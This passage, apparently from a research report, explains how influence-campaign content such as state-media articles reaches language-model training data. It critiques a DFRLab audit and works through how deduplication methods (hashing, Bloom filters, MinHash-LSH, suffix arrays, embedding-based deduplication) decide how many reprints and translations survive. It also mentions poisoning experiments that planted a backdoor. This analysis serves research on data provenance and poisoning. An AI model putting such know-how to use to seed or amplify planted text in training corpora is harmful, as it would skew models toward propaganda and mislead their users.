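The CGTN release advertised a documentary for the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War. The model still produced the film's title, *The Legacy of War*, when the researchers changed the model's settings. It also produced the correct telephone number and web address for some of the firms when given only a firm's name.

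A model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage or a telephone number by chance, so the matches are strong evidence that this text was in the training data. They do not show which page it came from. CGTN's release also went out through the distribution service PR Newswire, and other websites reprint RT, so either text could have entered the training data through copies that DFRLab never counted. DFRLab thinks the RT article's many captures probably explain why the model could reproduce it. This is plausible, but the audit did not compare the article with similar ones that the crawler had captured only once or twice, and it gives individual examples instead of a success rate.

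The failures are harder to interpret because models can reproduce only a small part of their training text, and usually not a passage that appeared once. Meta's filters may have removed the RRN pages, or the model may have trained on them without retaining the wording. DFRLab's heading that Doppelgänger "has made little progress in compromising LLMs" therefore goes beyond the evidence. A completion test also doesn't measure whether a model will state an article's claims as fact. Nobody asked the model whether the laboratories existed, and a model that can reproduce an article may still contradict it when answering a question.

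DFRLab acknowledges that presence in Common Crawl does not guarantee use in training, that Meta filters and removes duplicates from its data, and that no completion test can reconstruct a training corpus. It chose Llama because few base models of that size are public, and it describes the model as roughly two generations behind the leading systems.

DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training data, but it tested no model trained on them. It also cites the experiments with 250 poisoned documents, but those planted a backdoor, which is different from shifting what a model says about a war that thousands of other sources cover.

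### The chance that the archive holds at least one copy

The chance that a crawler stores at least one copy follows the same formula as the chance that at least one reprint survives to duplicate removal. If the crawler stores each of *n* copies independently with probability *q*, it is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If *q* is 0.1, roughly the share of known addresses that one crawl fetches, the original alone has a 10% chance of being fetched. With ten copies, the chance that at least one is fetched is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If *q* is 0.01, ten copies raise the chance from 1% to 9.6%. At the 46% coverage of the German university crawl, they raise it from 46% to 99.8%, only a little more than double.

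In practice, *q* varies widely between domains, and one well-placed copy can matter more than all the others. If ten copies are on obscure sites with *q* = 0.01, the chance that the crawler stores at least one is 9.6%. If one of the ten is instead on a well-linked news site with *q* = 0.5, the chance rises to 54%.

Copies on different domains are also closer to independent, as the formula assumes. Ten copies on one domain share the same limited number of places, and one line in robots.txt can exclude them all. Separate domains have their own limits and usually their own settings. But copies on a network of sites that share a template can all fail together, as the Glassbridge articles did. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the crawler cannot read the shared template, and that otherwise each copy has a 20% chance of being stored. The average *q* is still 0.1, but the chance of storing at least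 one of ten copies falls from 65% to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45%.

The expected number of stored copies is 10 × 0.1 = 1 in both cases. But with the shared template, the archive holds no copies if the template is unreadable and an average of two if it is readable, so duplicate removal discards more copies on average.

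## How exact and near-duplicate detection works

After a crawler has stored several copies of a text, the developer's software for removing duplicates mostly determines how many reach training. No single method finds every kind of copy, so developers usually run several, starting with the one that needs the least computation.

We can compare them using an example. A news agency sends out a 500-word story. Two sites publish all of it, and each adds 100 words of its own, such as a caption and links to related articles. A third site prints only the first 250 words and also adds 100 of its own. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter on this kind of matching, uses Associated Press stories as a standard case.

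### Addresses and whole documents

The check that needs the least computing compares only web addresses. The software keeps one page per address and discards the others, which removes repeat captures. It cannot find reprints, because each reprint has its own address. It also sometimes discards new text, for example when a site's home page has changed between two crawls. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, puts this check first for its efficiency.

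The next check covers the whole text of a page. A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. Identical texts always give the same number, and different texts almost never do, so the software can store one short number per document and discard any document whose number it already has. The Olmo developers used a 128-bit hash for this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a large open-weight model from the company Reflection, reports that the same step, using a hash called MD5, cut 245 billion pages to 97 billion.

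Changing a single character in a text changes its hash, so a reprint can easily escape exact matching. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes two copies of an agency story that were identical except that one opened with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)". The builders of the RealNews corpus hashed only the first 100 characters of each article, which should tolerate differences later in the text. But a Reuters story about motorcycles got in twice because one version had a photo caption at the top.

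In the running example, whole-document hashing finds no duplicates because each of the three pages contains words that the others don't. It works on automatic mirrors if the extraction software removes everything that differs between the sites.

### Bloom filters on paragraphs

Comparing smaller pieces of text finds more copies, but the software has to store far more items. A Bloom filter records them compactly. It is a long row of bits, all zero at the start. To record an item, the software applies several hash functions to it, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To look an item up, it checks the same positions. If any of those bits is zero, the item is definitely new. If all are one, the software has probably recorded the item before, though other items may have set the same bits by coincidence.

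*DataComp-LM* (2024), an open comparison of ways to prepare training data, applies such a filter to runs of 13 tokens. The software processes pages one at a time, splitting each into paragraphs. It deletes a paragraph if more than a set share of its runs, typically 80%, are already in the filter. Otherwise it keeps the paragraph and adds its new runs to the filter. It deletes the whole page if the share across the page is above the same threshold.

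Suppose the 500-word story has ten paragraphs of equal length, and each site adds two more of its own. The software keeps all of the first full page to arrive. On the other full page, ten of the twelve paragraphs (83%) are duplicates, so the software deletes the page. On the shortened page, five of the seven paragraphs (71%) are duplicates, and the software removes only those five, leaving the site's own 100 words. If the shortened page arrives first, the next full page loses five story paragraphs and keeps the other five. In either order, the model trains on each paragraph of the story once.

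False matches rarely cause a paragraph to be removed. *DataComp-LM* accepts a false match for 1% of new runs, but it removes a paragraph only when the share of matching runs passes 80%. If 60 of a paragraph's 100 runs are true repeats, false matches push it past that threshold less than once in 100 million cases.

A more important weakness is that the filter compares each page with all earlier text combined, so it can delete a page that nobody copied if each of its paragraphs has already appeared somewhere. When an article quotes a full paragraph to rebut it, the filter may delete the quotation and leave the rebuttal. The method also keeps any paragraph shorter than 13 tokens and misses thorough rewording. It is still in use, and *FLUX* (2026) describes a recent pipeline with the same 80% rule for paragraphs.

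### From shingles to minimum hashes

MinHash-LSH is the usual way to find near-duplicates. *LSHBloom* (2024) calls it by far the most popular method for language model data, and *Merlin* (2026) still describes it as dominant. The method grew out of work on search engines. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (1997), Andrei Broder and colleagues reduced each web page to a sketch of a few hundred bytes, from which they could estimate how much any two pages overlapped.

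The software first cuts each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a fixed number of words. A 500-word story has 496 five-word shingles if none repeats, one starting at each word except the last four. The Jaccard similarity of two pages, J, is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles that appear on at least one of them.

Calculating J directly for every pair of pages would take far too long. The Olmo developers had 12.7 billion documents left after exact matching, which form about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. MinHash speeds up each comparison, and locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) avoids most of the comparisons.

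MinHash uses a hash function that gives each shingle an effectively random number, which is the same wherever the shingle appears. For each page, the software keeps only the smallest number. Each distinct shingle across two pages is equally likely to have the smallest number. If the shingle that has it is on both pages, their minima match. If it is on only one page, that page has a lower minimum than the other. The chance that the minima match is therefore the number of shared shingles divided by the total number of distinct shingles across the two pages, which is J.

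One hash function gives only a yes or a no, so developers use many and estimate J as the share that agree. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) gives the standard error with *k* functions as √(J(1 − J)/k). FineWeb uses 112 functions, so each page, however long, becomes a signature of 112 numbers, and the standard error is about 0.04 when J is 0.7.

### Bands and the chance of detection

The software then divides each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers. Two pages become a candidate pair if at least one band is identical in both signatures. Sorting the bands groups these pages together, so the software doesn't have to compare every page with every other.

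For two pages with similarity J, one number agrees with probability J, and all the numbers in a band agree with probability Jʳ. The band fails to match with probability 1 − Jʳ, and all *b* bands fail with probability (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ. The chance of detection is what remains:

P = 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 bands of 8 numbers computed from five-word shingles. At J = 0.75, a band matches with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10, and the chance of at least one match among the 14 bands is about 77%. At J = 0.5, the chance of at least one match is 5%.

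Other developers chose different numbers. The table applies the formula to three settings, before any later check on the candidates.

| Jaccard similarity | FineWeb: 14 bands of 8 | Olmo 3: 26 bands of 11 | Lee and colleagues: 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.353 | 0.3% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 5% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.713 | 62% | 47% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 67% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 90% | 99.5% |
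| 0.90 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Longer bands make accidental matches rarer, and more bands give similar pages more chances to match. Using many long bands makes the chance of a match rise more steeply from "almost never" to "almost always" as similarity increases, but it takes more computation. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hash functions. *DataComp-LM* closely approximated their curve with 1,395, in 93 bands of 15. Penedo and colleagues used only 112, accepting more uncertainty near the threshold in exchange for less computation.

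### The wire story in numbers

Each page with the full story has 600 words and so 596 shingles. The two pages share the story's 496. Each also has 100 that the other lacks, including the four that run across the join between the story and the added text. This gives:

J = 496 / (496 + 100 + 100) = 496 / 696 ≈ 0.713

With FineWeb's settings, the chance of detecting this pair is 1 − (1 − 0.713⁸)¹⁴, or about 62%. The software would miss it nearly four times in ten, even though any reader would recognize the two texts as the same article.

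The shortened page has 350 words and 346 shingles, 246 of which also appear in a full page. Together the two pages have 346 + 596 − 246 = 696 distinct shingles, so J is 246 / 696, or about 0.353, and the software catches the pair about 0.3% of the time. Shortening the page accounts for most of the drop, since J would be about 0.5 and the chance of detection only 5% even if neither site had added a word.

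Jaccard similarity is low whenever two pages differ greatly in length, even if one lies entirely inside the other. Containment avoids this because it measures the share of the shorter page's shingles that also appear in the longer one. Here it is 246 / 346, or 71%. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) illustrates the difference with a corpus of Polish writing from before 1918. After a MinHash pass with a threshold of 0.8, a containment test on 2,944 sampled documents found that 180, about 6%, still had at least half their text elsewhere in the corpus.

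The Beam developers also use containment, but to keep benchmark questions out of the training data. They drop any training document that contains at least 30% of a question's 13-token runs, because the question may sit inside a much longer page. A similar test could find shortened reprints, but their main search for duplicates uses MinHash.

Small edits also lower J quickly, because each changed word alters up to five shingles. If an editor changes ten widely spaced words in a 500-word story, its similarity to the original falls to 446 / 546, or 0.82, and FineWeb's settings still detect the pair about 95% of the time. With twenty such changes, the similarity is 0.66 and the chance of detection is 42%.

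Detection depends just as much on text extraction. The example includes only 100 extra words per site because it assumes that the software has removed most of the menus and links. *DataComp-LM* compared extraction methods on 900,000 pages and found that Common Crawl's ready-made text averaged 2,824 tokens per page, while the output of two more selective tools averaged 1,329 and 1,179. If poor extraction left 500 words of site-specific text around each copy of the wire story, J would fall to 0.33 and the chance of detection to 0.2%.

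### Repeated passages and suffix arrays

A suffix array finds passages that recur anywhere in a corpus, even when the surrounding pages have nothing else in common. The software joins all the documents into one long string, then sorts every position in the string alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "banana", the first three entries point to "a", "ana" and "anana". Passages that start alike end up next to each other, so one pass down the list finds every repeat.

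Lee and colleagues looked for passages of at least 50 tokens, about 38 words, that occur in more than one document, and deleted each from one of the documents. Repeats shorter than 10 tokens are common in ordinary language, but the researchers found no false matches when they read through 25-token repeats, so they doubled that length for safety. In the example, this method catches the shortened version as well as the full copies. It deletes the agency's words from all but one page and leaves each site's additions.

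A suffix array needs more memory than the other methods. For C4, a 350-gigabyte corpus of web text, the array took up 1.5 terabytes, and a 96-core machine needed just under 12 hours to build it. It also misses near-duplicates that don't share 50 consecutive tokens, such as adverts that repeat a template with different place names, which MinHash can still match. Neither method replaces the other, but they largely overlap, since 77% of the C4 documents that MinHash removed also contained a repeated 50-token passage.

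The Olmo developers used a longer minimum of 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words. They also removed any stretch of text that had repeated passages at both ends and was at least 80% repeated. *Olmo 3* describes deleting "all individual occurrences" of other repeated passages, with no exception to keep one copy. If the software does that, a passage shared by two pages that MinHash failed to match would be deleted from both. Its amplification factor would be below 1, because the reprint would have caused the original to be deleted too.

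Deleting passages can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Lee and colleagues warn that attributions often recur across documents, so the software may remove the attribution and leave the claim. It could likewise remove the notice that marks a press release as paid content and leave the release, since a distributor's standard notice appears on many more pages than any one release.

### Checking candidates by edit distance

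The slowest comparison counts the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other. Edit similarity is 1 minus the ratio of this edit distance to the longer document's length. Its running time can grow with the square of the documents' length, so developers compute it only for pairs that MinHash has flagged. Lee and colleagues counted a pair as duplicates only if its true Jaccard similarity and edit similarity were both above 0.8.

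Edit distance accounts for order, which Jaccard similarity largely ignores. If both sites put their 100 words after the wire story, replacing those words turns one page into the other, and the edit similarity is 1 − 100/600, or 0.83. If one site puts its words before the story and the other after it, the change takes 100 deletions and 100 insertions, and the edit similarity is 0.67. The Jaccard similarity is 0.713 in both cases.

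A check of this kind removes false matches, but it also discards some true ones and cannot recover pairs that MinHash missed. The two full copies of the wire story would fail the Jaccard test at 0.8 even when their bands matched, so both would stay in the data. FineWeb removes more in this case because it accepts any band match without a further check.

The next table shows what each method does when the software compares another page with a full copy of the story already in the corpus.

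| Method | Another full copy | The half-length copy |
|---|---|---|
| Address or whole-document hash | Both pages stay | Both pages stay |
| Bloom filter on 13-token runs | The new page goes | The new page keeps only its own 100 words |
| MinHash with FineWeb's settings | One page goes, 62% of the time | One page goes, 0.3% of the time |
| MinHash, then true Jaccard above 0.8 | Both pages stay | Both pages stay |
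| Suffix array that keeps one occurrence | One page keeps only its own 100 words | One of the two pages loses the shared 250 words |

*DataComp-LM* gives a rough idea of how much this matters for real web text. On one pool of 76 billion tokens, whole-document hashing removed 13%, MinHash 18%, the Bloom filter 26% and a suffix array 33%.

### Grouping by chains of matches

MinHash produces pairs of matching pages, but a popular text may have hundreds of copies, so the software has to combine the pairs into groups. Most developers do this by chaining matches. If pages A and B both match page C, all three join one group even if A and B do not match each other. The software then usually keeps one page per group.

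Chains can catch shortened versions that direct comparison misses. Suppose newspapers print the wire story at 500, 400, 320 and 256 words, with no additions. The longest and shortest versions have a similarity of 0.51, and FineWeb's settings match them directly only 6% of the time. But each version has a similarity of about 0.80 to the next shorter one, and each of those pairs matches 92% of the time, so the chain usually joins all four.

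Large families are also easier to detect than pairs, because a copy needs to match only one of the others. Suppose there are ten full copies of the story, each with 100 different words added. Two copies match on a band only if all eight of the band's minimum hashes come from the story on both pages. A single minimum comes from the story with probability 496 / 596, or 0.83, so a given band on a given page qualifies with probability 0.83⁸, or 23%. Over 14 bands, a page has a 97% chance of at least one qualifying band, but it matches another page only if that page qualifies in the same band. With ten copies, a page matches at least one other about 96% of the time, compared with 62% when there are only two copies.

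The matched pages nearly always form a single group, so the ten copies leave about 1.4 pages on average, almost exactly as many as two copies leave. A hundred copies would leave only about 3.6, so reprints after the first add very little weight. These figures assume that every site prints the whole story and that the software compares all the pages with one another.

A chain of near-duplicates can connect pages that have little in common, because small differences add up from one page to the next. *Finding near-duplicate documents*, a set of Princeton course notes, points out that near-duplication is not transitive. Templated pages are especially prone to forming such chains. Lee and colleagues found flight adverts with the same wording but different airports and dates, and a template with thousands of such pages can produce long chains.

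The Olmo developers dealt with this by rechecking each group. For groups of fewer than 500 documents, they calculated the true Jaccard similarity of every pair, using three-token shingles. Larger groups would have needed too many comparisons, so they reran MinHash on them at a much stricter setting of 200 bands of 31. *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) instead set a minimum similarity for every pair within a group. The drawback is that the groups depend on the order in which the software processes the documents, and two close duplicates can end up in different groups.

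### Settings in recent reports

Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe much the same tools with different thresholds. The Beam pipeline has three stages: a hash of the full text, MinHash to suggest pairs, and edit distance to confirm them. Its developers accept some false matches so that it runs fast and misses few duplicates. For very repetitive groups and very long documents, the software sometimes skips the edit-distance check and removes the lower-ranked page anyway.

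The Chinese retailer JD.com chose a stricter definition of a duplicate. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes splitting text into shingles of seven units and using 128 hash functions, with a Jaccard similarity threshold of 0.9. If those units are words, two sites' copies of the 500-word story fall below the threshold when each site adds more than about 27 words. Both full copies in the example would normally stay in the corpus. According to the report, most of the duplicate code JD.com removed was exact copies of files, which the threshold hardly affects.

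Similarity thresholds are comparable only when they are applied to the same kind of shingle. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which works with multilingual data, uses FineWeb's 14 bands of 8 hashes and then requires an estimated similarity of 0.8, but its shingles are five characters long instead of five words. Unrelated pages in the same language share many five-character runs, so two pages can reach 0.8 with less shared wording than they would need with five-word shingles.

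Some developers also check new text against data they have already processed. *PUFFER* (2026) describes an index that stores the bands of earlier releases, so the software can discard a new page if it matches an old one. A reprint that appears a year after the original would then be discarded. Storing each band as a 64-bit number can cause false matches, but the risk is less than one in a million per document, even with a trillion stored numbers per band.

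*UltraData-Code* (2026) groups similar program files with 17 bands of 15 and keeps half of each group, rounded up, instead of the usual single copy. The more projects include a library, the more copies of any passage in it therefore remain in the training data.

### Which copy remains

Pipelines also differ in which page they keep. FineWeb's software keeps one at random. The Olmo developers kept an arbitrary copy among exact duplicates and the most recently crawled page among near-duplicates. *Wieszcz-XIX* and *SomaliWeb v1* keep the longest document. A Bloom filter keeps whichever page arrives first. The Beam developers rank pages by source and quality, and for identical code files they prefer the repository with more stars and forks, which indicate popularity on GitHub. *UltraData-Code* also ranks files by stars.

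The choice of which copy to keep affects a text's weight whenever more filtering follows. Suppose an article appears on ten pages and the software groups them together. Nine pages, including the original, each have a 0.2 chance of passing the later filters, and a reprint on a respected news site has a 0.9 chance. If the software keeps a random page, the article's chance is (9 × 0.2 + 0.9) / 10, or 0.27. If it keeps the best page, the chance is 0.9. The original alone would have had a 0.2 chance, so the amplification factor is 1.35 under the random rule and 4.5 under the quality rule, although the software keeps only one copy in both cases.

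The choice of which page to keep also determines the wording the model trains on. For example, editors might delete a false 20-word sentence from a 500-word encyclopedia article while nine scraper sites still carry the old version. The two versions have a similarity of about 0.95, so MinHash almost always groups them. Keeping one of the ten pages at random then preserves the false sentence nine times in ten. Keeping the most recently crawled page does not reliably solve the problem, because the crawler may have visited a scraper site after it last visited the original.

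## Translations and rewritten versions that text matching misses

MinHash-LSH, suffix arrays and Bloom filters compare wording, so they can find a copy only if it keeps enough of the original's word sequences. A translation keeps almost none, and even a close paraphrase may keep few. Software has to compare what documents mean to find these versions. Some developers now do this, though mainly to remove pages built from templates.

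### One sentence in three versions

Suppose a news site publishes this sentence:

> The mayor of Lyon said on Monday that the new bridge would cost 40 million euros.

A second site rewords it:

> The mayor of Lyon put the price of the new bridge at 40 million euros on Monday.

A third site translates the original into French:

> Le maire de Lyon a annoncé lundi que le nouveau pont coûterait 40 millions d'euros.

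| Shared with the original | Reworded | French |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words, out of 15 | 11 | 3 |
| Three-word sequences, out of 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Five-word sequences, out of 12 | 0 | 0 |

The reworded sentence keeps most of the original words but never five in a row, and FineWeb's software compares five-word sequences. If every sentence in an article changed this much, the Jaccard similarity between the two versions would be zero and MinHash could not match them. Real rewrites usually leave a quotation or a stock phrase intact, but this rarely produces a match. At a similarity of 0.1, FineWeb's settings detect about one pair in seven million.

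Even a change of spelling can prevent text matching from detecting a copy. *Wieszcz-XIX* notes that a clean transcription of an old Polish book and a scan of an edition in period spelling are "invisible to literal shingles", although a reader would recognize them as the same work.

### Comparing documents by meaning

Semantic deduplication compares embeddings instead of word sequences. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual method comes from *SemDeDup*, in which Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with images but also tested C4, the corpus of web text. For text, it has four steps:

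1. A small language model processes each document, and the software stores the model's internal values at the last token as the embedding.
2. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters of near neighbours. The researchers used 11,000 clusters for C4.
3. Within each cluster, the software calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of documents.
4. It treats pairs above a chosen threshold as duplicates. From each group of duplicates, it keeps the document least similar to the centre of the cluster and deletes the rest.

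The cosine similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* is:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24 / 25, or 0.96.

Lee and colleagues removed about 4% of C4 with MinHash. Abbas and colleagues removed 20% with embeddings, and a small model trained on the remainder did as well as one trained on the full dataset. At strict thresholds, the embedding method mostly deleted templated pages that differed only in a place or a name.

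Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) found similar pages in Common Crawl text that had already been deduplicated with MinHash, including adverts for Nike shoes generated from a single template. Their method, D4, first uses SemDeDup to remove a quarter of the documents. It then clusters the rest again and discards the most typical documents, which are those nearest the cluster centres. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected data matched the baseline with about 20% fewer training steps. The second step would probably remove more reports of a story that many sites tell in similar terms than reports of an unusual story, whether or not the reports were copied.

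### Where to set the threshold

Independent reports of the same event are similar in meaning, and so are an article and its rewrite. A similarity threshold low enough to delete rewrites therefore also deletes independent reports.

The most detailed error rates come from *CuraWeb*, an English corpus built by the Chinese company Meituan. Meituan used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label pairs of documents with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 1, then measured how often matches in each similarity range were false.

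| Cosine similarity | False matches, one match enough | Points per match | False matches under the points system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 37.5% | 8 | 28.0% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 34.8% | 7 | 21.9% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 42.2% | 6 | 23.1% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 54.5% | 5 | 29.7% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 65.8% | 4 | 35.5% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 71.6% | 3 | 34.5% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 85.0% | 2 | 44.4% |

Of every 100 pairs in the lowest range, 85 were not duplicates. Raising the threshold to 0.92 avoids removing documents from those 85 pairs, but it also leaves the 15 true duplicates in the data. No threshold in the table works well, because more than a third of even the most similar pairs were not duplicates.

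Meituan uses the points system to reduce these errors. Each match adds points to a document's total, and the software deletes the document only if the total exceeds 10. A single match is never enough, so an article and one rewrite of it both stay, and the amplification factor at this step is 2. Two matches above 0.96 are enough, so a text with many close versions is more likely to lose some of them. After MinHash had finished, this step cut the corpus from 7.97 billion documents to 6.42 billion, a 19.4% reduction. The developers mainly found templated pages, such as salary calculators for different states, and repeat captures of pages that had changed slightly, so the reduction doesn't measure how much rewritten news the method catches.

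The best test for news is still the one by Silcock and colleagues, who had annotators match reprinted newspaper articles by hand. They scored each method by how well its groups agreed with the annotators', with 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Comparing word sequences scored 75.0. An embedding model built to measure general similarity of meaning scored only about 70, presumably because it matched different reports of the same event. Training that model further on pairs of articles labelled as reprints or not raised its score to 91.5, and using a second model to check the closest pairs raised it to 93.7.

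The trained model's false matches were typically articles that shared a quotation, separate reports of the same story, or updates with later news. It might also match a fact-check with a planted article that the fact-check quotes at length, and the software could then delete the fact-check. The model missed reprints mostly when editors had cut them heavily or the scans were very poor. Most sentences in these reprints were unchanged, so the test does not show how well the method would find articles that a chatbot has entirely rewritten, as at DC Weekly.

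On RealNews, hashing with a strict threshold found only about a tenth as many groups of near-duplicates as the trained model did. Even allowing for the model's false matches, text matching missed most of the duplicates there.

A similarity threshold chosen for one embedding model can't simply be used with another. *CuraWeb* reports that one candidate model gave over 40% false matches at high similarities because it was biased towards the way texts begin. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a corpus for the manufacturing industry, uses a distance threshold of 0.15 with a different model. If that distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, as in SemDeDup, the similarity cut-off is 0.85, which is not necessarily looser than a cut-off of 0.90 in *CuraWeb*.

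Developers may also choose the threshold for reasons unrelated to copying. Abbas and colleagues adjusted theirs until the remaining data reached the size they wanted, and *D4* always keeps 75%, so the number of rewrites of an article that survive depends partly on how much data the developer wants. Results from Kazdan and colleagues suggest that the same threshold would also delete a larger share of a larger corpus. They embedded about 190 million documents that had already been through text matching and drew samples of increasing size. The larger the sample, the more similar each document's nearest neighbour was, and above about ten million documents the similarity rose faster than their baseline predicted.

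### The cost for a whole corpus

In the *D4* experiment, Tirumala and colleagues needed about 888 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time to embed 400 billion tokens. At that rate, embedding the 9.7 billion documents in the Olmo web pool, or about 8 trillion tokens, would take roughly 18,000 GPU hours, which a large developer can afford. In *D4*, better data saved about 4,300 GPU hours in training a single model, nearly five times as many as the embedding took.

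Comparing the embeddings would take far more computing time without clusters. On one GPU, Silcock and colleagues took 8.6 hours to embed 10 million articles and 3.1 hours to compare them. Embedding time grows in proportion to the number of documents, but the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of that number. For 9.7 billion documents, the comparisons alone would take about 2.9 million GPU hours. Dividing the documents into 11,000 equal clusters cuts this to about 260 hours, plus the time needed to form the clusters. However, the software never compares two versions of a text if they fall into different clusters.

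Hashing the same 10 million articles took 3.7 hours, almost all of it on an ordinary processor. This difference helps explain why developers run MinHash first and use embeddings, if at all, only on the documents that remain. NVIDIA now offers ready-made software for the SemDeDup steps, but it requires GPUs. *SemHash-LLM* (2026) still describes the computation needed for embeddings as hard to control across billions of documents. It proposes training a model to compute compact hashes based on meaning, then using a language model to check selected cases further.

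### One article in twenty languages

Multilingual pipelines usually sort documents by language before they look for duplicates. For *FineWeb2*, which covers more than 1,000 languages, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) ran MinHash with FineWeb's settings on nearly 100 Common Crawl snapshots together, but compared each document only with others in the same language. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) also applies MinHash across crawls for most languages, but to save computation it compares English, Russian and Chinese pages only within a single crawl. One reason to treat languages separately is quality, and *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on European Portuguese, cites recent work showing that pipelines designed for a particular language give the best results.

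Text matching therefore sorts the copies of an article translated into twenty languages into at least 21 groups, including one for the original. If five sites carry the article in each language, perfect matching within each language would reduce the 105 pages to 21. Comparing all the languages together with MinHash would not reduce them further.

The number can exceed 21 because two translations of one text into the same language may also differ. In *ReasonXL* (2026), a set of training examples in five languages, some English samples appeared twice, and the translation model worded each copy differently. The developers removed the duplicates in English and then deleted the matching translations using the samples' ID numbers, which translations on the web don't have.

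Translations add exposures only if the developer trains on those languages. The Olmo and CuraWeb pipelines discard pages that are not in English, so only one of the 21 groups would remain. The only translations that add exposures in these corpora are those into English, such as the Russian state media stories that DC Weekly published. But developers of multilingual models usually train on the versions in other languages too. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) describes the standard practice as treating originals and translations as independent examples.

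Embeddings can match translations if the model that computes them was trained on many languages, but published tests are small. *mR3* (2025), a paper on a model that grades other models' answers, used embeddings to find and remove exam questions that also appeared in a second test set, possibly in another language. It set a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 after inspecting the Chinese questions. For some language pairs, such as Italian and Chinese, no two questions reached 0.7, so it treated the 20 most similar question pairs as matches instead. If similarity scores for web pages also vary this much between languages, a single threshold would miss many translations.

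Developers may not want to remove translations anyway. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), removing all bilingual documents from the training data cut a standard translation score from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents with parallel text, a small part of those removed, raised it to 20.2. The benefit may not extend far beyond translation. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compared four models whose training data contained between 0% and 5% translated text, and found little or no effect on how closely the finished models' representations of different languages aligned. Some researchers still add translations deliberately, as with *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a corpus of documents translated across 36 languages.

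### What developers disclose

The clearest public evidence that a leading developer removes duplicates by meaning comes from *GLM-4.5* (2025), the Chinese company Z.ai's report on its large language model. The developers found many similar pages that software had generated from templates. MinHash could not remove these pages, which had received high quality scores, so the developers also ran SemDeDup. A missed duplicate can matter more than usual here because the model trains on the highest-quality pages more than three times. *GLM-5* (2026) describes its web data as building on the GLM-4.5 pipeline, which suggests that SemDeDup is still in use.

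NVIDIA also uses the method, but on video. Its *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes removing about 30% of the training clips this way. By contrast, the three stages in *Olmo 3* all compare wording.

The GLM reports describe one company's practices, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta may not share. There is no comparable evidence that any developer removes duplicates across languages from a whole corpus. The multilingual part of the GLM-4.5 data comes partly from FineWeb2, where MinHash had compared documents only within each language. Until a developer reports otherwise, it is safer to assume that duplicate removal leaves at least one version of a translated article in every language used for training.

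## How much duplication training corpora contain

Developers usually report duplication as the share of a corpus that their software removed. That share depends on the text, the method, and which documents the software compared. The DataComp-LM developers, for example, removed between 13% and 33% of the same pool, depending on which of four methods they used.

If deduplication software removes a share *r* of the documents and keeps one from each group of duplicates, each distinct text had an average of 1 / (1 − r) copies, including the one kept. A removal rate of 50% means an average of two copies per text, and 75% means four. Few texts are close to the average, because most appear once and some appear thousands of times.

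### Early measurements

In 2021, Lee and colleagues measured duplication in four English datasets already in use by other researchers. Using MinHash, they identified 3.04% of the documents in C4 and 13.63% of those in RealNews as near-duplicates. (The figure of about 4% given earlier for C4 probably also includes training documents that matched the part of C4 set aside for testing.) The RealNews rate was higher largely because different news sites had published the same articles with slightly different formatting. The rate in English Wikipedia was only 0.39%, and most of the duplicates were automatically generated pages, such as the results of sports games.

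These rates understate duplication on the web. Simpler methods had already removed duplicates from C4 and RealNews, so Lee and colleagues counted only what those methods missed. C4 also comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot, so it has no repeat captures from other months.

The search for repeated passages of at least 50 tokens found more duplication, covering 7.18% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% in RealNews. But on a benchmark of single sentences from news commentary, it found only 0.76%, compared with 4.86% for MinHash. Nine in ten of those sentences were shorter than 50 tokens, so the search could not match them even when they were identical.

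Most groups of near-duplicates in C4, about 1.8 million of them, were pairs. But 280 groups had more than 5,000 members each, and together they held at least 15% of all the near-duplicates. The largest group had 250,933 members. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times, even after the original clean-up. These numbers come mostly from templated pages, and no count of newspaper reprints comes close to them.

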